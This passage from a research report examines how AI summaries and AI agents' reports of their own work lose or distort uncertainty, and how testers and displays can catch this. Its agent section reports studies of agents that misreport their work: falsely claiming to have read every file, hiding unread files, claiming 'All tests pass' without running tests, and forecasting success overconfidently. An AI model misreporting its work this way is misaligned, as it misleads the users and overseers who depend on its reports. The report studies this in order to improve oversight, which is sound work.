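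Failure to recognise hedges is probably not the main reason models change them. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages with definitions of the five levels, and it identified the right level 78% of the time. But in its own rewrites with the basic prompt, it had kept the right level for fewer than half of the conditions it mentioned. A program could therefore draft a summary, compare each hedged claim with its source, and reject any draft that changed the level. Both teams suggest such checks, but neither tested one. Gemini's accuracy was lowest for "possible", so a checker built on it would be least reliable for one of the most common hedges in clinical notes.

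## How AI summaries change readers' judgments

Several experiments have tested whether AI summaries change what readers think of a product or a political topic, or whether they accept an AI's recommendation. Few have measured how certain readers say they are.

### Summaries and reviews of the same product

Amazon shows AI-written summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested how such summaries affect shoppers. They asked 278 people in the US to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. At each stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned each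 participant to see either the summary first or the reviews first for all four products.

The positive reviews came from customers who gave four or five stars, and the negative ones from customers who gave one or two, but participants saw only the text. The researchers took Amazon's own summaries and reversed the judgments in them, so that a fast autofocus became a slow one. Each participant saw every combination of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews once, so the summary and the reviews disagreed for two of the four products.

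Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence as the change in a person's rating immediately after seeing it, counting movement in the source's direction as positive. Summaries moved attitudes by an average of 0.64 points and buying intentions by 0.61. The effect depended heavily on content and position, as these estimates from the study's regression coefficients show:

| Movement towards the summary (points) | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
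|---|---|---|
| Attitude, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Attitude, negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Buying intention, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Buying intention, negative summary | 1.35 | 0.56 |

Negative summaries changed people's ratings far more than positive ones did, but the rating scale may exaggerate the difference. People who have read only a seller's description probably start out fairly positive, and someone who starts at 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point but fall by three. The regression adjusts for the earlier rating, but it makes the same adjustment for positive and negative summaries, even though a high starting rating leaves less room to rise than to fall.

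The researchers expected people to side with the AI summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but people sided with the reviews. The first two rows of the next table give regression estimates averaged over the two orders.

| | Reviews | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in attitude when the sources agreed | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Movement in attitude when they conflicted | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Attitude unchanged when they agreed | 43.2% | 55.0% |
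| Attitude unchanged when they conflicted | 22.5% | 46.2% |

One participant said, "I listen to people over AI," but the human reviews and AI summaries also differed in style. One negative review of the camera came from a photographer whose shutter jammed during a paid shoot, while the negative summary made general complaints. The experiment never showed the same text under both a human and an AI label, so it cannot separate trust in human authors from the effect of a detailed story.

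### Whether the first source keeps its influence

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor their judgment on the first source they see. In their main test, ratings moved more overall when the summary came first. But reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, whereas anchoring should have given them more influence when they came first.

Anchoring also implies that the first source still affects the final rating after people see the second. We can check this roughly with the published estimates. People can't know about a conflict until they see the second source, so we assume the whole effect of conflict belongs to that source. On that assumption, a summary shown first moves attitudes by about 0.9 points, and reviews that contradict it then move them back by about 1.7, leaving the final rating 0.8 points from the starting point, on the reviews' side. If the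 reviews come first, they move attitudes by about 1.1 points and a conflicting summary moves them back by 0.5, leaving the rating 0.6 points on the reviews' side.

People therefore seem to have ended up with similar ratings whichever source they saw first. This is an approximation from averages, and comparing the final ratings directly would be better evidence. But it suggests that order matters most for readers who stop after the first source. Participants had to see the second source, whereas Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center report that people are less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appears. A shopper who reads only a negative summary would keep the full drop of about 1.5 points.

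*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw AI summaries of publicly debated issues with people who saw none. Those who saw summaries shifted their attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support towards the summary's position. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intended behaviour or policy support.

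### Whether readers notice the influence

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by how much they had helped. Reviews had the best average rank, at 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. Participants had some sense of what had influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have had more influence, but the correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.25).

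When people misjudged which source had influenced them more, they usually underestimated the summary. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more, which the researchers call "unrecognized reliance." People made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. The researchers say that summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them higher (27% to 28% of cases against 15.6%).

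Those figures are inconsistent. If people ranked the summary higher in 15.6% of cases and were wrong in about 5%, they were right in about 11%. Adding the 28% in which they underrated the summary makes 39%, well above the paper's 27% to 28%. How ties were handled may explain the gap, because many people did not change their rating after one or both sources.

Helpfulness also differs from influence as the study measured it. Suppose a summary criticises a camera's battery and a shopper's rating falls from 4 to 2. The shopper then reads four reviews that describe the same fault, and the rating stays at 2. By the study's measure, the summary had an influence of 2 and the reviews had none. But the shopper could reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they gave grounds for believing the complaint. Cases like this, in which the first source gets credit for everything the two have in common,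 probably explain some of the apparent lack of awareness.

If part of the effect is real, telling people to be sceptical of AI may not help much, since these participants already preferred human reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest showing people afterwards which source influenced them most, but they did not test this.

### Summaries that turn criticism into praise

Real summaries can also depart from the reviews they are based on. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and how it affects buying decisions. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

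The label changed in 26.42% of cases in the published paper and 21.86% in the preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Both figures are averages over models and types of text. The published paper added Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B to the preprint's four models, and these two changed the label more often.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries would be wrongly counted as changes. That is close to the 14.5% to 16% that the preprint found for three of its four models on Amazon reviews. But a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label too, so the errors are probably not independent, and the true share of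 wrongly counted changes should be lower.

The researchers tested the effect on 70 people. Those who read a summary chose the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The published abstract gives this result as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the percentage-point difference between the rounded figures, 84% and 52%. The relative increase was about 60%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the product.

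ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of household product, so neither percentage is necessarily the share of shoppers who would buy. If that description is right, 52% is about what random choice would produce. The statistical test also seems to have treated each choice as independent, although its result implies roughly 700 choices, or about ten per person. That would overstate the evidence, but a difference this large would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for repeated choices by the same person.

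The main limit on the finding is the selection of summaries. As Alessa and colleagues explained to the paper's reviewers, participants saw only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The preprint's results for Amazon reviews show how rare these were:

| Change in label, Amazon reviews | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
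| Neutral or negative to positive | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 21.2% |
| Any change | 16.0% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 34.5% |

These models toned down praise more often than they turned a lukewarm or bad review into a good one. A shopper would see the kind of summary used in the experiment about once every 25 reviews. If all other summaries had no effect, shoppers would choose a product about 1.2 percentage points more often on average (4% of 31 points). The increase could be smaller, because summaries that tone down praise might discourage shoppers.

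The experiment also lacked a group that read faithful summaries, so part of the gap could come from summaries being shorter or easier to read than the originals, although the reversed verdict seems a likelier cause. ScienceBlog describes a review of a Samsung tablet that opened with praise, then criticized its battery, storage and connections, and ended with the customer returning it. The summary presented the faults as minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths. A reader would learn about some of the faults, but not how serious they were for the customer.

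### Online discussions that look balanced

A summary of many people's opinions can mislead readers about how many people hold each view. Suppose 16 of 20 commenters support a plan for a cycle lane and 4 oppose it. The summary "Some commenters welcome the plan, while others worry about the cost" is true, but it would also be true if the commenters were split 10 to 10.

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI summary on 144 people who read simulated online discussions. One kind described the arguments in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The prose summaries made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their own opinions less. The percentages moved readers towards the majority's view more than the comments alone did.

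Readers who believe a lopsided discussion is balanced are mistaken, but changing their opinions less may not be a mistake. Reading 16 comments in favour of a cycle lane could sway someone through repetition alone, and a prose summary might protect against that. Following the majority may or may not be sensible, depending on how much its members know. For example, 20 commenters might each independently have a 55% chance of choosing the right one of two answers that were equally likely beforehand. If they split 16 to 4, the majority would be about 92% likely to be right. The split would be much weaker evidence if commenters copied one another, and political questions may have no right answer.

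According to a review of the paper on the CHI 2026 map, a website about research from the conference where the paper appeared, an AI model wrote the comments, and participants saw the summaries before the comments. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a summary shown after the comments might have had less influence. On a real site, readers might also skip the comments, leaving the summary as their only guide to how opinion was divided.

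### Reasons attached to a recommendation

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's written explanations of its assessments affect people's decisions. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

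Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those who worked alone to make the decision that the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. This comparison accounts for agreement that would have occurred without the AI. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased agreement further. The rationales were most effective when they were persuasive and consistent across the criteria for judging an idea.

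People who saw rationales agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only recommendations, but their decisions were no better or worse overall. Both groups made better decisions than people working alone. In a choice between two options, each switch to the AI's side either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the rationales caused 20 extra switches and quality stayed the same, about ten would have corrected mistakes and ten would have created them. The rationales therefore seem to have persuaded people about equally when the AI was right and when it was wrong, although the experiment could have missed a small difference in quality.

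According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a 2026 version of the study found that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with people working alone. This may differ from the earlier account only in whether a small improvement counted as statistically significant. In both accounts, adding rationales made people follow the AI more without helping them decide better.

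These findings also depend on what counts as a good decision. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the standard was the judgment of four experts. Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, but an expert panel may also undervalue such ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* notes that people usually don't learn how a rejected idea would have performed.

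That paper suggests withholding rationales from people who screen ideas. This may be sensible when they have no good way to check the reasons, as with a prediction that an untested invention will fail. But it would be a poor general rule, because in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a description that people could check against the request helped them reject wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. The kind of judgment may also matter. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), an earlier version of the innovation study, found that when the AI judged that an idea failed subjective criteria, people who engaged more deeply with its advice agreed with it more, particularly if the AI gave no rationale.

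### Whether lost uncertainty causes the change

These experiments show more clearly that summaries change people's judgments than that missing hedges or other signs of doubt are the reason. Someone who thinks a camera has a 65% chance of working well and someone who thinks it has a 95% chance might both say they are "likely to buy" it. A summary could therefore raise a reader's confidence from 65% to 95% without changing their rating.

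Most of the experiments also changed more than certainty. Wang and colleagues reversed each summary's verdict but kept its wording about equally firm, so people would have had reason to change their ratings even if the summary had conveyed every doubt in the reviews. In the study by Alessa and colleagues, the summaries changed a neutral or negative opinion into a positive one, so a reader who wanted the product more after reading one was responding sensibly to false information.

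The other two experiments come closer to isolating uncertainty. Govers and colleagues' prose summaries left out how opinion was divided, while their percentages stated it. Lane and colleagues added reasons to an AI's recommendation. The reasons could have made the recommendation seem more certain, but they could also have drawn attention to real weaknesses in an idea, and the study's measure of agreement cannot separate these effects. Steyvers and colleagues did ask for probabilities and found that longer explanations raised perceived confidence, but they tested explanations of a model's own answers, not summaries of other people's documents.

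Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had enough information to decide. People felt they did in 89.3% of cases when the summary and the reviews agreed, and still did in 80.6% of cases when one praised the product and the other condemned it. Disagreement between sources therefore gave some readers a reason for doubt, which a summary could remove by blending conflicting reviews into a single verdict.

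## What AI agents report about their own work

An AI agent summarises its own work, whereas a language model summarising a radiology report or a customer review uses a source someone else wrote. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or search the web. The software around the model keeps a record of every step and its result, often called a log or trace. This record is the source for the final report, which the agent writes when it stops and which serves as the display for the user.

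Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that researchers studying trust in automation used to assume that a designer chose what the operator would see. An AI agent writes the report of its work itself, but it does not write the record of what it did, so anyone with access to that record can check the report against it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to search 100 supplier contracts for a clause that allows price rises without notice. The agent opens 60, finds no such clause and stops. If it reports "I read all 100 contracts and found nothing", it makes a false claim. "I reviewed the supplier contracts and found nothing" is arguably true, but doesn't disclose that 40 contracts went unread. "I read 60 of the 100, and I'm 95% sure the rest are fine" discloses the gap, but the 95% may be far too high. Someone can detect the false claim or the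 undisclosed gap by checking the record of the agent's work, but testing whether its confidence is calibrated requires outcomes from many tasks.

### Claims to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five reviewing tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the settings of a cloud system, deciding whether a payments program was ready for release, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks. Each task had 100 to 519 files, few enough for every proprietary model to hold all the text at once. The researchers prompted the agents to describe the scope of their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

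Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

To detect unread files, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They used a generous test, counting a file as read if a tool returned even one of those lines to the agent or to a helper agent working for it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of unread files.

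Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues count both kinds of report as misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across the twelve models. The table shows the proprietary models.

| | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs with a false claim | Incomplete runs with an undisclosed gap | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
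|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

Two thirds of Grok 4.6's incomplete reviews did not disclose that they were incomplete, yet a test that looked only for false statements would rank it as the most honest of these models. In one report, GPT-5.6 Terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not disclose that it had never opened 85 of them. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one.

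A user who reads that a review was complete can't tell which kind of run produced the claim. Agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, and the claim could have been true in only 366 runs. Even if all 366 of those reports made the claim, about 53% of all such claims would be false.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that read something from every file. The extra misses came mostly from not reading, and the false claim itself didn't cause them. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (77%), partly because many of the admissions came from the difficult proof task, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

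In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of helper agents. Agents reported 70% of planted defects with helpers and 50% without. Helpers also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that delegation does not make reports more honest, which is right for incomplete reviews. For someone deciding whether to require helpers, the relevant figure is the share of all runs with misleading reports, which fell from 46% to about 31%.

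These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers designed the collections of files to test thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though their experiment did not test this. They note that OpenAI gave the same explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

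### Reports from real programming sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, records and reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, a report mentioned only 9% of the agent's actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 at listing the kinds of action in the record, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. "I updated the login page" might sum up a dozen edits but would count as one. The reconstructing model was also told not to add steps that an agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a developer would guess that an agent had read a file before editing it.

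The comparison with plans is more specific to agents. They abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take. To see whether reports followed the plan or the work, the researchers reduced all three texts to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

$$\text{drift} = \frac{LCS(R,P) - LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here *R*, *P* and *L* are the sequences for the report, the plan and the log, |*R*| is the length of *R*, and *LCS* is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring any steps in between. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55).

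Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers classified the steps. They sorted plans and reports by their wording, but sorted the log by tool and command. If an agent planned to "update the file", used a shell command to do it and then reported that it had updated the file, the plan and report might both count as writing and the log as running a command. The agent would seem to have abandoned its plan and then reported the plan instead of the work, even though it had followed the plan and reported its work accurately.

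The examples the researchers checked by hand are clearer. One report included the sentence "All tests pass", but the record contained only searches through the test files and no command that ran a test. A developer might well release a program relying on that sentence.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. This sample probably underrepresents errors that are hard to notice, because a user had to notice each one first.

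Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong place, so the request the changes were meant for hadn't been updated. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

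### Forecasts of success

An agent can describe its work accurately and still be wrong about whether the work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked separate copies of each model to estimate the probability of success at different stages. One copy saw the task and the existing code before work began, and others saw the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Two more saw the finished code changes, one of them with instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

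| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates fell during the work, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude they fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's estimate of 17% was too low. The copy that was shown only the finished changes then estimated success at 61%. A likely reason is that it was shown tidy code without the false starts that led to it, though the instructions also differed, since the copies shown the work in progress were told to consider signs of confusion. A user who reads only a final report is in much the same position.

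None of the estimates separated successes from failures well. Estimates made before the work had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, and those made after it had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where random guessing would score 0.5. The earlier estimates did slightly better for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for both good and bad work. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling this model's original estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. The rescaled estimates would still be a poor guide to which piece of work to check, because rescaling does not make them better at distinguishing good work from bad.

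Stronger models have since replaced these three. If a model kept predicting 73% and its success rate rose to 73%, it would no longer be overconfident on average, but it might be no better at recognising its failures. Training may help with that. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's confidence at each step on whether the whole task eventually succeeded, and finds that this can make even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome.

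### Whether people find the errors

If an agent's reports are unreliable, users could read the record of its steps instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps as text and screenshots.

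In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent answered wrongly in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, it could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

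For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
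| Confidence when they found an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgments per display, the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new display therefore made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

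The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. A requirement got one whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't, so the new display made some of the agent's false claims more convincing.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a diagram that let people open each step of the finished work to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people judged whether an agent had completed its task, and were right in 65% of sessions with the diagram and 30% without it. Those who succeeded had usually compared several kinds of evidence. But every task in the study contained an error, so a display that merely made people more suspicious would also have raised the score.

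More effort does not always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

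Participants did their own checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 of these checks could have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

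An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs replication.

### Checked, unchecked and assumed

A complete record of an agent's work contains the evidence but takes too long to read, and a short report can leave gaps unmentioned. Making the report longer will not solve this if the added text only describes steps that went well. The most useful additions are details that would change what the reader does next.

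In the contract example, suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that exactly one of the 100 contracts contained the clause, and that the agent would have spotted it in any contract it read. After 60 contracts without the clause, the chance that it is in the other 40 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

If reading the other 40 contracts counts as a loss of 1 and missing the clause as a loss of 10, leaving them unread has an expected loss of 2.9, so someone should read them. A manager who believes the agent read everything will see no reason to, and neither will one who trusts the agent's 95% forecast and so puts the expected loss at 0.5. Knowing that 40 contracts remain unread is therefore more useful to the manager than the forecast, because the manager can work out the risk from that number.

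A report could cover this in three short lists:

- **Checked:** what the agent examined or tested, with a link to the step in the record that supports each result.
- **Unchecked:** what it did not open, could not find or did not test.
- **Assumed:** what it filled in for itself, such as an estimated child's price at the aquarium.

Some agents already come close to stating exactly what they checked and what they didn't. In one review of the 240 proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 line by line, gave the number from each folder, and said the main gap was the 113 proofs it had not read. In the Python study, participants would have known what to test if they had been told that "the checks passed, but none of them covered refunds."

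The software around the agent could write much of the list of what the agent didn't check without relying on the agent's honesty, since Smyth and colleagues' method identifies unread files from the record of the agent's steps alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software could also mark claims such as "all tests pass" when the record contains no step that verified them. Assumptions are harder to extract, because an agent may not record that it made one. Listing them also may not help people catch more errors, since participants in the third Magentic-UI study used the listed assumptions but found no more of the wrong answers.

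Another option is to have a program read the whole record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were false or unsupported, as were about 3% of those it did not flag. If these missed errors were independent, a report with ten unflagged claims would have a 29% chance of containing at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same reports, but it would still be too high to justify a green check mark beside the whole report.

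## Testing whether uncertainty reaches the reader

The manager didn't know about the 40 unread contracts, and the doctor didn't know about the embolism. In each case, the information could have been lost at several stages. A tester can find out where by following a case through four points: the source, the text a model generates from it, the display, and the reader's belief and decision. Comparing each point with the next reveals different failures.

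| Comparison | Failure it can find | Example from the breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| Source with later diagnoses | Probabilities that were wrong from the start | Only 20% of patients given a 41% chance of embolism have one |
| Generated text with source | Claims that the model dropped, strengthened or broadened | "Consistent with pneumonia" leaves out embolism |
| Display with generated text | Words that the layout hides or outweighs | The sentence about embolism appears only after a click |
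| Belief with display | Words that the reader misses or misreads | A doctor takes "cannot be excluded" to mean 2% |
| Decision with belief | A choice that doesn't follow from the belief | A doctor puts embolism at 30% but orders no scan |

A program that compares a text with its source may find every hedge intact, but the reader can still miss the uncertainty. Suppose the model writes, "Pneumonia is possible. Pulmonary embolism is also possible." The hospital's software then adds the bold heading "Pneumonia" and, on a phone, shows only the first sentence. Even a doctor who opens the rest may treat the second "possible" as routine caution, having seen the word in hundreds of reports.

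Testing only the source and the final decision would show that something went wrong but not where, so the hospital might rewrite its summaries when it only needed to move a sentence up the screen.

The display is the easiest point to check. A tester can take screenshots on the devices people use, copy the words visible without a click, and judge them the same way as the full text. Someone still has to look at the colours, order and icons, because a transcript would not show a misleading green check mark.

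### Judging the text with a checklist

Belem and colleagues measured certainty distortion by asking a model which of two texts sounded more confident. A checklist asks more specific questions about what changed. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for checking a summary against its source. The questions come in five groups of six, and one group covers certainty. It asks whether the summary:

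- presents an uncertain or conditional claim as definite
- adds confidence or precision that the source's wording does not support
- uses words such as "likely" and "possible" at the same strength as the source
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- keeps claims tied to the people, studies or evidence behind them
- turns a hypothesis or early finding into an established fact.

A judge model scores each question from 1 to 10, and a program averages the scores within each of five groups. A small neural network then uses these averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. Sheth and colleagues trained the network on human-labelled English examples and applied it to other languages without further training.

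On news summaries in eight other languages, the method had an average balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 72.0% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy averages a method's accuracy on faithful summaries with its accuracy on unfaithful ones. These figures cover faithfulness as a whole, so a method could score this well by catching wrong names and numbers while missing many lost hedges. Before relying on the certainty questions, a tester should try them on texts in which someone has deliberately added or removed a hedge.

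The questions also detect lost doubt better than added doubt. Four of the six cover only overstatement, so they would miss a summary that changed "is" to "may be". If the judge answers literally, a high score is bad on those four questions and good on the other two. A perfect summary would then score 1 on four questions and 10 on two, for an average of 4, while the worst possible summary would average 7. Reversing the four scores before averaging, or reporting all six separately, would avoid this.

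None of the certainty questions asks whether the summary left out a possible diagnosis. A tester who cares about the scan could add this question: "Does the summary mention every diagnosis to which the source gives more than 10%?" Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* that specific questions like this tended to work well, although no way of writing checklists was best for every model and task.

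They also tested when a checklist helps. Each judge model evaluated a response ten times without a checklist, and used one only if its verdicts varied enough. This selective use helped significantly in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist when the judge chose the better of two responses, but never when it rated a single response from 1 to 5. The human raters agreed only moderately on the rating task, so their scores were an unreliable standard for the judges. Still, the result is a reason to have a judge compare two summaries of the same source instead of rating each one alone.

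Models can misread conditional checklist questions, which *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) lists as one source of disagreement between models and people. The first certainty question is conditional because it applies only if the source expresses doubt. A "not applicable" option would help when the source expresses none.

Judge models are also somewhat inconsistent. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts after trivial changes, such as a repeated request or a random string of characters in the instructions. The researchers chose cases where judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates may be lower on ordinary texts. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce this noise.

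Repeating a test won't remove a consistent bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the order of two answers hardly affected the language-model judges of 2026, but that wordiness still biased all five it tested. This could distort a comparison between a full list of probabilities and a one-line summary, because the list is longer. Judges may also be biased against hedges. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adding hedges to a stronger model's answers cut its win rate from 58.6% to 22.8%, although the content was the same. Newer judges may do better, but a company that picks summaries by a general quality score should check that it isn't selecting the most confidently worded ones.

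### Whether people rely on a phrase

A checklist can confirm that "I'm pretty sure" still appears on the screen, but not how readers interpret it. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a trivia game. Players see a question and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They can rely on the agent or choose to look up the answer later. Relying on a right answer earns points, relying on a wrong one loses points, and looking it up scores zero. Because the answer is hidden, players have to judge mainly by the agent's wording.

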